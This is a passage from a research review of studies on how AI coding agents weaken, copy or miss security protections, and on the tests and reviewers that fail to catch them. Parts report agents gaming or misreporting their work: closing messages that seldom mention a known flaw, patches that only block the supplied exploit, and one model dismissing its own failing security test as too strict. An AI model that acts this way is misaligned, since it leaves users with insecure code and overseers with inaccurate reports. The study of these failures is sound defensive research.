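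Some requests led the model to remove protections. In the first round of one series, GPT-4o deleted the check that kept a program within its memory limits when asked for speed. In another, it responded to a vague request for improvement by simplifying a database query and dropping the parameterised form that had prevented injection. With feature requests, the flaws came from the added code. A function that validated login tokens gained a cache, support for more protocols, stored data and password recovery, and each addition introduced a flaw. Some increase in flaws is therefore unsurprising, because the later programs did more. Human programmers adding the same features might also have introduced flaws, but the experiment had no human comparison.

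Requests for better security helped in 27% of rounds, mostly early ones, when the model added input validation and other obvious checks. Later rounds introduced subtler faults that outweighed these gains. For example, GPT-4o replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions and added mismatched layers of encryption. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited understanding of security. The study's design probably contributed too, since it required ten rounds of changes whether or not the code still needed any.

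*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, again with GPT-4o, using 24 Python and Java programs and four similar kinds of request. This gave 96 series of ten rounds each. In 43.7% of the series, the final program triggered more scanner warnings than the original. The rate was 52.8% for feature requests and 28.6% for requests to strengthen security. These two rates are best read as approximate, because neither corresponds to a whole number of the 24 series in its group.

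GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found more warnings at the end in 10.5%, 6.2% and 4.2% of series, respectively. For these models they counted only critical and high-severity warnings, whereas the GPT-4o figure includes warnings of every severity, so the lower rates don't show that the newer models did better. Neither study tested a model from 2026.

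### Fixed constraints on each edit

Scanning the code after every round and rejecting any change that adds warnings can still miss security problems, as Chen and colleagues show. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing because the database queries were still parameterised. In another, a model asked for "an administrator shortcut" added a route around the permission checks.

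Their alternative is to identify the protections in the code before each edit and make their survival a condition for accepting the change. They call these protections anchors. Some anchors are functions with telling names, such as those beginning with "validate". The system finds others by tracing how user input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, and noting the functions that guard the way. An anchor can also state an invariant, for example that every route to a sensitive operation must pass a permission check. If $P$ is the current program and $P'$ the proposed one, the system accepts the change only if

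$$\text{tests pass} \;\land\; V(P') \le V(P) \;\land\; \text{size of change} \le B \;\land\; \text{anchors hold},$$

where $V$ counts scanner warnings and $B$ is a limit on the number of changed lines. After a rejection, the model gets a description of the failure and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system keeps the old program.

The condition $V(P') \le V(P)$ guarantees that the number of warnings never rises over a whole series. But it says nothing about weaknesses the scanner doesn't detect, so Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for those in the first and last versions. They compared several safeguards on GPT-5-Nano:

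| Condition for accepting a change | Series with more serious scanner warnings | Series with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| No new scanner warnings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests pass and no new warnings | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system with anchors | 0% | 2.1% |

Checking only the tests or only the scanner results was associated with more hidden weaknesses than no check. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may take a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt bolder changes. The evidence for this is thin, because each row has only 96 series and the difference between 12.5% and 20.8% (12 and 20 series) could be chance. Also, when the researchers required both passing tests and a clean scan, the rate was the same as with no check.

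The drop to 2.1%, or two series, is more convincing, though the programs were single files averaging 124 lines and the measure depends on one model's judgement. The system also completed only 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without conditions.

How well an anchor works depends on what it requires. In the refactored invoice service, an anchor that requires `may_read` to appear somewhere in the file would accept the faulty CSV handler, because the PDF handler still contains the call, but one that requires a permission check on every route to an invoice would reject it. Chen and colleagues found anchors by analysing existing code, so their method is best suited to preserving protections that the code already has.

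### Copying flaws from surrounding code

Agents also learn from code they don't change. An agent usually reads similar functions before adding a new one, so that the new one fits in. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tests whether the agent also copies their security flaws. The researchers built 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, they removed code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description of what it did. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the relevant protection.

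One task came from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file path, and a file for another type of card contained similar logic. In the secure version, that file had a bounds check, which keeps the program within its reserved memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read the file in both versions but wrote a bounds check only when the file had one.

Each model attempted each task five times. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and a known attack no longer crashed it. With secure code nearby, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were secure, and with insecure code nearby, 42% were. The researchers repeated the experiment with different instructions, and the gap between the two versions varied across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra:

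| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| A warning about existing bugs, or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

The common instruction to follow the project's conventions made insecure nearby code more harmful. Warnings helped, but insecure nearby code still led to less secure results. With the general reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were secure when the nearby code was secure, but only 68% were when it was insecure.

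The gap combines two effects, since secure examples may help and insecure ones may harm. The C and C++ tasks can't separate them because there was no neutral version of the surrounding code. A second experiment separated them by having agents write 96 web applications, either alone or in a project that already contained unrelated applications. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller than in the C and C++ tasks, probably because the agents didn't need the neighbouring code to write the new application. Neighbours whose weaknesses couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference.

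In this second experiment, telling the agents to be careful with existing code also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, rather than rejecting only the insecure parts.

The researchers worry that each copied flaw becomes an example for later edits, so that a code base steadily gets worse. Their experiments cover only one step, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the process. Suppose each new piece of code follows only the piece before it, and let $s_n$ be the probability that piece $n$ is secure. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates,

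$$s_{n+1} = 0.91\,s_n + 0.42\,(1 - s_n).$$

This settles at about 82%, whether or not the first piece was secure. Under these assumptions, a secure code base would get worse for a while and then stop, and a very insecure one would improve. But real agents read more than one example. In the web experiment, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one, so a code base with many copies of a flaw could be harder to improve than the formula implies.

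The agents often recognised the copied flaw when asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs. The researchers put this question to three of the models after runs that had reproduced the known vulnerability, and on average the models named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often the models would report bugs in sound code. In separate copies of the same conversations, they asked why the model had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of answers the models cited similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence by itself, but these answers are consistent with the controlled comparison.

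The user would rarely have learned of the problem without such a question. The closing message mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's vulnerable runs, 5.9% of Claude Opus 5's, and none of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or GLM 5.3.

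## Tests that miss attacks, and tests the agent writes itself

If an agent doesn't mention a flaw, the user depends on the tests to find it. Counting the access rules of the invoice service gives an idea of how much an ordinary test suite leaves out. The service has five kinds of caller: an anonymous visitor who hasn't logged in, the invoice's owner, the accountant, a colleague of the owner, and an outsider, meaning somebody like Mallory who has an account but doesn't work for the company. Each of them can attempt four actions:

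| Caller | List | Read | Edit | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Owner | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Accountant | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Colleague | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Outsider | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

That makes 20 combinations, of which the service should allow six and refuse 14. A feature request describes what people should be able to do, so a suite written from it tests only the six allowed combinations. All six tests pass on a service with no permission checks. They also pass on a service that only checks whether the caller has logged in, which refuses the four anonymous combinations but allows the other ten forbidden ones.

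Writing 14 more tests is not much work. The colleague and the outsider need separate tests even though their rows are identical, because a handler might admit everyone from the owner's company and refuse everyone else. The 20 tests still wouldn't cover everything. People can also read an invoice as a PDF or a CSV file, and each additional route adds five combinations. Some of the faulty handlers described earlier also fail only under certain conditions, such as when the cache already holds a copy of the invoice.

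Whoever writes the 14 tests has to know that the service should refuse those requests, which they can learn from the table but not from the code of a faulty service.

### The oracle problem

Programs can generate test inputs in large numbers, but working out the right result for each one is much harder, and software testers call this the oracle problem. Suppose the developer asks an agent to write tests for the original download handler, the one without an ownership check. The agent reads the handler, finds that any logged-in user gets the PDF, and writes:

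```
test logged_in_user_can_download:
    session  = log_in("bob")                   # Bob is a colleague
    response = session.get("/invoices/1041")   # Alice owns 1041
    assert response.status == 200
```

The test passes and records the missing check as expected behaviour. If a developer later adds the check, this test will fail, and an agent told to make the tests pass may remove it. The agent wrote a new test from the only evidence it had, so this isn't deliberate tampering.

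Older test generators such as EvoSuite have the same weakness by design. They run the program and record what it does, which is useful for regression testing, where the aim is to catch later changes in behaviour. Language models could in principle do better, because they can guess what the programmer intended from names and comments. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested this with four models on code from 24 Java projects. The models mostly captured what the code did rather than what it was meant to do. They did better when tests had meaningful names chosen by developers instead of EvoSuite's automatic ones. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so its accuracy figures are out of date.

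The usual way of prompting makes the problem worse. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 15 of 20 methods that use language models to generate test oracles put the program under test in the prompt, while only 6 include a specification and 4 include documentation.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code first affects the tests a model writes. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python problems ten times each. For each problem, they chose the hardest fault to detect among the wrong solutions that failed at most half of the reference tests. Tests the models wrote before any code existed detected 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent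 difference.

Writing the tests first therefore helps, but tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. The benefit may be smaller for an omitted permission check, because a model that doesn't check ownership in the handler may not test for it either, even if it writes the tests first.

### Generated tests in a project's history

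A test that treats a fault as intended behaviour can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this with 145 accepted pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They introduced small faults into the changed code, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could catch when given the correct and faulty versions together.

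Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. Its task was to write a test that ran the changed lines, and it had up to six turns to make the test pass. Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| On faulty code | On correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
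|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes | passes | misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | is wrong either way | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In these terms, the test in which Bob downloads Alice's invoice enforces the fault, Alice's own test misses it, and a test that passes only if the service refuses Mallory reveals it. In one example from SciPy, the researchers had reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred, so it would fail as soon as somebody repaired the function.

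Tests that enforced a fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. Part of this gap arises because many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code, which discards every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. If they had applied the rule strictly, none of the remaining tests would have revealed the injected fault, and between 11% and 29% would have enforced it, depending on the project. A coding agent that keeps revising its own tests until they pass has much the same problem. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report a failing generated test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding the test.

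To see how long the problem lasts, the researchers inserted each fault into later versions of the same project, up to 49 pull requests later, and ran the test that enforced it. In the last version, 83% to 91% of these tests still accepted the fault. In nearly all the other cases, developers had since rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault for 36% of the fault-test pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. When the researchers put up to 24 faults into one code base at once, the generated tests still enforced most of them.

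These histories are simulated, and the projects' developers never saw the faults or the generated tests, so the figures don't show how soon a real team would have noticed something wrong. The study used only one small model, and a stronger one might flag suspect code more often. None of the faults was designed as a security flaw, although a reversed comparison in a permission check would be one. A missing check may be harder for a model to detect than a reversed one, because no line of code looks odd.

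### Giving an agent tests to run

Tests can also influence the code that an agent writes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, asked 15 models, all running in Claude Code, to write four kinds of network software in Python. One was a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. The others were a program that reassembles messages sent in fragments, a forwarder that passes web (HTTP) requests on to another server, and a firewall. Each model had three attempts at each program under each of these conditions:

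- **No tests.** The agent received a description of the program's functions. It couldn't run its code and had one attempt.
- **Functional tests.** The agent could also run code and had five to eight tests for each kind of program. If the finished program failed any, it had up to three rounds to repair it.
- **Functional tests and security rules.** The agent received a full security specification as well.

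Even in the first two conditions, the agents had a short note listing the security properties for every program except the DNS resolver. None of the supplied tests contained an attack. Afterwards, the researchers ran 26 attacks of their own. They had confirmed beforehand that each attack failed against a secure program and succeeded once they disabled the matching protection.

Attacks on HTTP forwarders written by the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time without tests, 42% with tests, and 25% with both tests and security rules. The attacks used contradictory or invalid information about a request's length, which can make the next server mistake part of one request for a second, hidden request. All of the forwarders written with tests but no security rules passed their functional tests.

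Li and colleagues suggest that an agent repairing code to pass tests can introduce weaknesses into it, but the evidence for this is weak. With four attacks on each of three programs, 25% and 42% are three and five successes out of 12. If tests had no effect and the 12 attempts were independent, a difference at least this large would arise about two thirds of the time. Also, every program in the second condition passed its tests the first time the researchers ran them, so nobody sent a failure back for repair. The agent may have run the tests and changed its code before submitting it, but the study doesn't show that such a change caused the flaw.

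The effect wasn't general either. These are the median attack success rates across the models, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Program | No tests | Functional tests | Tests and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 24% (10–33) | 26% (15–37) | 15% (11–23) |
| Fragment reassembly | 2% (0–9) | 0% (0–88) | 0% (0–19) |
| HTTP forwarder | 0% (0–25) | 0% (0–42) | 0% (0–25) |
| Firewall | 0% (0–0) | 0% (0–17) | 0% (0–0) |

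Functional tests hardly changed the medians, but the highest rate rose for all four programs. This could mean that tests made a few models' code much less secure. However, the highest of about 15 rates is a noisy measure. Some programs written without tests also didn't work properly, and may have resisted attacks only because they were broken.

The rise to 88% is harder to dismiss. It comes from Kimi-2.6, whose three reassembly programs passed every functional test, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. When fragments of a message overlap, different machines may combine them differently, and an attacker can use this to get a harmful message past a filter. The safe response is to drop the whole message. The note had listed that rule, but Kimi-2.6's programs sorted the fragments by position and joined them without checking for overlaps. The functional tests sent ordinary fragments, so a program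 could pass them without ever rejecting a message. Without tests, attacks on the same model's programs succeeded at most 9% of the time. With the security specification, its programs checked for overlaps, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

The DNS resolvers show how a functional test can cover only half of a rule. A DNS answer includes the length of time a resolver may keep it, and the security specification capped that time so that a harmful answer couldn't stay in the cache for months. The supplied tests checked that answers expired on time, but not that the resolver shortened times above the cap. Of the 14 models that produced a resolver, seven wrote programs that stored the time unchanged, even with the cap in the specification. Li and colleagues blame the tests, because a program could pass them by accepting any time, however long. That is plausible, but they didn't try giving models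 the security specification without the tests, so they can't separate the influence of the tests from an ordinary oversight.

### Repairs that pass tests and reviewers

Several systems include a second agent to review the first one's work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for insecure code that had passed every functional check in seven agent frameworks. Three use a single agent, and the other four divide the work among roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer, each played by a language model.

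The frameworks attempted 150 Python tasks, which produced 1,030 valid runs. In 85 tasks, the agent received a short piece of insecure code and had to write a secure version. In the other 65, it had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project, and the prompt included the type of weakness. Security was therefore part of the request, unlike in most of the experiments described so far.

The researchers set aside code that didn't parse or that failed the functional checks, which covered whether the code imported correctly and passed any tests available for the task. They screened the rest with Bandit and with a scoring formula that looks for user input and dangerous operations in the same code. This gave 252 candidates. One researcher then read every candidate, and the team confirmed 170 as "silent failures":

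| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | The agent renamed variables and added a length check but still passed user input to a system command. |
| Inadequate defence | 36 | The agent restricted file paths by comparing text, which an attacker can get around. |
| New flaw | 52 | The agent wrote a secret key into otherwise correct login code. |

Here, unlike elsewhere, "omission" includes leaving a dangerous call in place after a request to fix it. The inadequate defences may be the easiest to overlook. For example, a text comparison that accepts any path beginning with `/srv/invoices` also accepts `/srv/invoices-private`. This check passes a functional test with an ordinary path and a security test that tries only `/etc/passwd`.

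Most of the new flaws in the table came from frameworks with several roles, especially ChatDev and MetaGPT. These frameworks often produced configuration files and other material nobody had requested, and 32 of the 52 new flaws were in configuration. Functional tests written for the requested code may never check such files.

In the confirmed cases that included a reviewer, the reviewer rarely noticed the flaw. One task involved reading a file whose name came from the user. The planner divided the work into reading the file and formatting the response, but left out restricting users to files in a safe folder. The programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it did everything in the plan.

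This doesn't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because the 170 include only flaws that remained in the final code, not those a reviewer caught and had repaired. The frameworks with several roles had more silent failures per run, roughly 19% against 12% for single agents, but they also generated more files in which a flaw could appear. Every role in every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the planner and the reviewer were likely to share blind spots. The reviewer's instructions probably matter too. This reviewer checked whether the work was complete, whereas newer models often named a flaw they had copied from nearby code when researchers asked them directly about bugs.

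The total of 170 is also a poor estimate of how common silent failures are, because Bandit and the scoring formula can miss flaws such as an absent ownership check. The manual review removed false alarms but couldn't add flaws the screening had missed. A second researcher independently examined 35 cases and agreed substantially, but not completely, with the first.

### One exploit is also a narrow test

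A security test that runs a real attack is much better than one an agent could satisfy by adding a comment. But if the test runs only one attack, an agent can block that attack and leave the vulnerability in place. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents repair memory flaws and similar vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Benchmarks of such repairs often supply one input that crashes the program, and count the repair as successful if the crash no longer occurs.

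One example was a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. One compiler rule used the wrong number, so the arguments in some 15-argument calls were left unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory outside its bounds. The developers corrected the compiler rule.

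The agent instead added a check, at the point where the program had crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the supplied exploit, but similar code elsewhere had no such check, so a slightly different Ruby program could still trigger the invalid read. If the first argument was a list, it passed the new check, and mruby silently used the wrong arguments. The equivalent in the invoice service would be to learn that Mallory can download Alice's PDF, add a check to the PDF handler, and leave the CSV export open.

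PatchBench has 213 repair tasks from 32 projects. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so a patch at the site of the crash is unlikely to be enough. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code, because agents often reproduced the developers' published fix almost exactly. They then tested 11 agents with increasingly strict checks:

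| Check | Tasks passed by the best three agents |
|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | over 97% |
| Several related exploits no longer work | 75–82% |
| The program also still behaves correctly on harmless input | about half |

Across all 11 agents, checking only the supplied exploit gave a success rate 1.83 times as high, on average, as the full set of checks. For the best three agents, most of the drop came from the last check. Many patches stopped the attacks but damaged the program's ordinary behaviour.

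The selection of tasks makes these rates lower than they would be for vulnerabilities in general. But agents also patched the symptom in an older benchmark that didn't select tasks this way. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 of its tasks in which the developers' fix was outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64% of them, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function named in the crash report and still passed the test.

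Shen and colleagues produced the additional exploits by fuzzing, which generates many inputs automatically and keeps those that crash the vulnerable program. Crashes are convenient to test for because a crash is a failure whatever the program was meant to do. Mallory's download doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer would also need the access rules to recognise it as an attack. The researchers checked ordinary behaviour by comparing each agent's program with one containing a fix they had audited by hand. A developer repairing a new vulnerability has no such program. For the invoice service, the table of callers and actions could partly replace it, since the table gives the expected result for 19 variations on Mallory's request.

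## Whether agents lack the knowledge, overlook it or cheat

An agent that patches only the place where a program crashed might not understand the underlying fault, might never have looked for one, or might have stopped because the supplied exploit no longer worked. The patch looks the same in each case, just as a missing ownership check looks the same whatever caused it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can mention security in the request, ask the same model to review its code, or read what the agent wrote while it worked. The explanations predict different results:

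| Explanation | A security reminder | Review by the same model | The agent's notes during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the knowledge | changes little | finds nothing | don't mention the risk |
| The agent overlooks the issue | helps | finds the flaw | don't mention the risk |
| The agent games the tests | may help, if it changes what counts as success | finds the flaw | mention the risk, and the agent proceeds because the tests pass |

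### Reminders and self-review

The one-sentence reminder in LSCBench gave no technical advice, so the three models that gained 16 to 22 points from it must already have known much of what they needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, which fits a lack of knowledge better.

Self-review also suggests that models often write flaws that they can recognise. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, models that had copied a flaw from nearby code named it in about 70% of cases when asked about bugs. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that proves logical statements, to confirm vulnerabilities in generated code. It gave 89 of the vulnerable samples back to the models that had written them, which recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable.

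A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100% on those 89 samples. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) used a harder test, pairing each vulnerable function with its fixed version. Five open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, mostly gave the same written verdict on both. Wiryadi also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On real vulnerabilities with a fix confined to one function, the probe rated the vulnerable version as riskier in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations therefore held some information about the flaw that was missing from their answers. Some of the success in *Broken by Default* may reflect a readiness to call code vulnerable. This is less of a concern for the 70% figure, because the model had to name the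 specific flaw.

"Knowledge" also covers several abilities. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, asked models 6,382 questions about secure coding, drawn from 456 published rules, and separately tested code the models wrote. The models scored far above chance on the questions, and those with higher scores tended to write more secure code, but many still failed to turn the rules into secure programs. Patir and colleagues point out that a model may know a rule but not recognise that it applies, apply it incompletely, or put the check in the wrong place. A model that can explain broken access control may not connect it with a request for a PDF download.

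In *SecReason* (2026), between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working programs from six models failed security tests. Mentions of security in the models' reasoning didn't reliably prevent these failures.

### An audit of 200 deployed applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for causes in applications that people had put online. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078. They kept only projects in which an agent had made the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 projects that qualified, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. They drew 200 of these at random.

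Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub's Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After the researchers merged the duplicates and removed flaws that an AI hadn't introduced, 2,125 candidates remained. For each candidate, another agent tried to trace an attack through the code and trigger it on the live site with a harmless request, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two researchers then examined every remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

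To check what the audits might have missed, two outside experts reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the reports. They found no additional vulnerabilities. On Juice Shop, an application with a maintained list of known flaws, the audit method found 95.7% of them.

Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%), with a median of six among those 182. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Broken access control was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. Injection flaws affected 54%, although Tenzai had found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in its 15 applications. The models, users or sample size could explain that difference. Deng and colleagues studied only open-source applications and had no comparable set written by people, so the 91% doesn't show that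 people write safer applications.

### Eight ways the vulnerabilities arose

For each vulnerability, two researchers read the code, its comments and the history of changes, and described how the flaw had come about. They sorted the causes into eight failure modes, which they grouped as defects of memory, objective or knowledge:

| Group | Failure mode | Example | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
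| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A new access check protects new addresses but not 11 older ones. | 110 (9.3%) |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A note says to add password verification later, and nobody does. | 50 (4.2%) |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The application "encrypts" login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse. | 174 (14.7%) |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | To get around a login error, the agent adds a route that bypasses login. | 100 (8.4%) |
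| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The project's instructions ask for a secret key to be hidden with a simple letter-shifting cipher. | 9 (0.8%) |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the error goes unnoticed. | 13 (1.1%) |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code puts outside text into a page without making it harmless. | 658 (55.5%) |
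| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent expects the user to keep database backups private, but the user publishes them. | 72 (6.1%) |

More than half of the vulnerabilities come from hidden security rules, which the request didn't state. These cases closely match what this report calls omission, while side effects of function fixes are cases of weakening.

The knowledge group contains 752 vulnerabilities (63.4%), but it may include cases where an agent knew the relevant rule and overlooked it, since the resulting code is the same as if the agent had never learned the rule. The history of changes can show that an agent removed a login check after an error appeared, but it can't show what the model would have answered if asked about the missing rule.

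### Replaying 70 of the vulnerabilities

To find out what would have prevented the flaws, Deng and colleagues randomly selected 70 of them, covering every failure mode except hallucination. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, requested the same functionality again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability came back. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra with a short, non-expert prompt. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. They ran all eight configurations three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs.

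These are the shares of runs that brought the vulnerability back:

| Configuration | Memory | Objective | Knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 29.4% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Harness with security-hardening instructions | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
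| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 15.7% | 27.5% | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 17.6% | 31.9% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the failure rate on hidden security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%, though the request didn't tell the model any rule it might have lacked. Most of those flaws in the baseline runs therefore look like oversights. Lack of knowledge or ability probably matters more for the weaker model, which reintroduced the flaws much more often than the baseline model did. The stronger model did about as well overall as the baseline, with 55 failed runs instead of 54.

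Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. After reading the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement. Some of the details may also have led the agents towards an insecure design. Longer instructions aren't necessarily safer if the extra text leaves out the security rules.

Asking agents to review their changes hardly helped, which is surprising because models often recognise their own flaws when researchers ask about them. This may be because an agent told to "review your changes" mainly checks whether the feature works. The experiment didn't test asking for a security review specifically.

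In 90 of the 434 runs that brought a vulnerability back (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the code. This partly fits the gaming explanation, but an agent trying to cheat would have little reason to warn the user. The records also don't establish that agents left the flaws in order to pass tests. The clearest case of an agent doing so is probably from LSCBench, where Kimi-K3 sometimes dismissed its own failing security test as too strict.

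### Agents that repeat a flaw they have fixed

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents that have just fixed a vulnerability are less likely to write the same kind again, as one would expect of a human programmer. The study ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used 14 small Python tasks on which all three agents had written working but insecure code. Each agent saw the failing security tests, but not the name of the vulnerability, and tried to repair its code. If it succeeded, it later received other tasks that invited the same type of weakness (CWE).

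The agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities. In a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

A new session starts without the old conversation, and fixing a bug doesn't change the model, so an agent could remember the lesson only by writing it down. The agents had memory features, but none wrote a note unprompted. When the researchers asked for one, the agents wrote it in 28 of 36 cases, but almost half of the notes described functions or fields specific to the old task. The notes helped with variants of that task and had no clear effect on different tasks with the same type of weakness. Keeping the whole repair in the conversation had the same limitation.

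Guo and colleagues then tried giving the agents security guidance without any earlier failure. More specific guidance worked better:

| Text added to the prompt | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from an OWASP guide | 24.2% |
| Only the principles relevant to the weakness | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle rewritten for this kind of code | 16.7% |
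| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% |
| A description of the correct fix | 8.1% |

These agents often failed to recognise where a rule applied. They could repair most of the flaws once a test failed, and rewriting a general principle for the code at hand also helped, so their weak response to the one-line reminder does not by itself mean they lacked the knowledge. Reminders may have helped more in LSCBench because the models that gained most there are much larger than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model used here. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible guess.

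#### A library that learns from failures

PRECEPT writes the more specific kind of guidance automatically. It starts with a library of published security principles, runs the agent on training tasks and attributes each failure to a principle that was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict. A revised principle states when it applies, what the code must check and what the code must still allow. For example, a general rule about redirects becomes a rule for when the destination comes from the user's request. PRECEPT accepts a revision only if fresh runs suggest an improvement and show no clear drop in how often the code works, with a tolerance of three points.

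With the final libraries, the agents repeated a type of flaw that had already been fixed in 11.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% when they used their own notes. On task families not used in the learning, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to between 97.1% and 98.5%. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 9 to 12 points, but only to about 50%, because many programs still didn't work.

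The method had no significant effect on real projects. Guo and colleagues tried it with Codex on SusVibes, where the joint pass rate on the 48 test tasks was 6.9% with or without the library Codex had developed on similar tasks. They examined 30 tasks on which the code worked but remained insecure. About half required knowledge of the project itself, such as the permission rules of a content management system. On ten of the 30, Codex never opened any of the library's documents.

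An agent can have broad knowledge of security and still lack information a task requires, such as the rule that the accountant may read every invoice but may not delete any.

### Direct evidence of cheating

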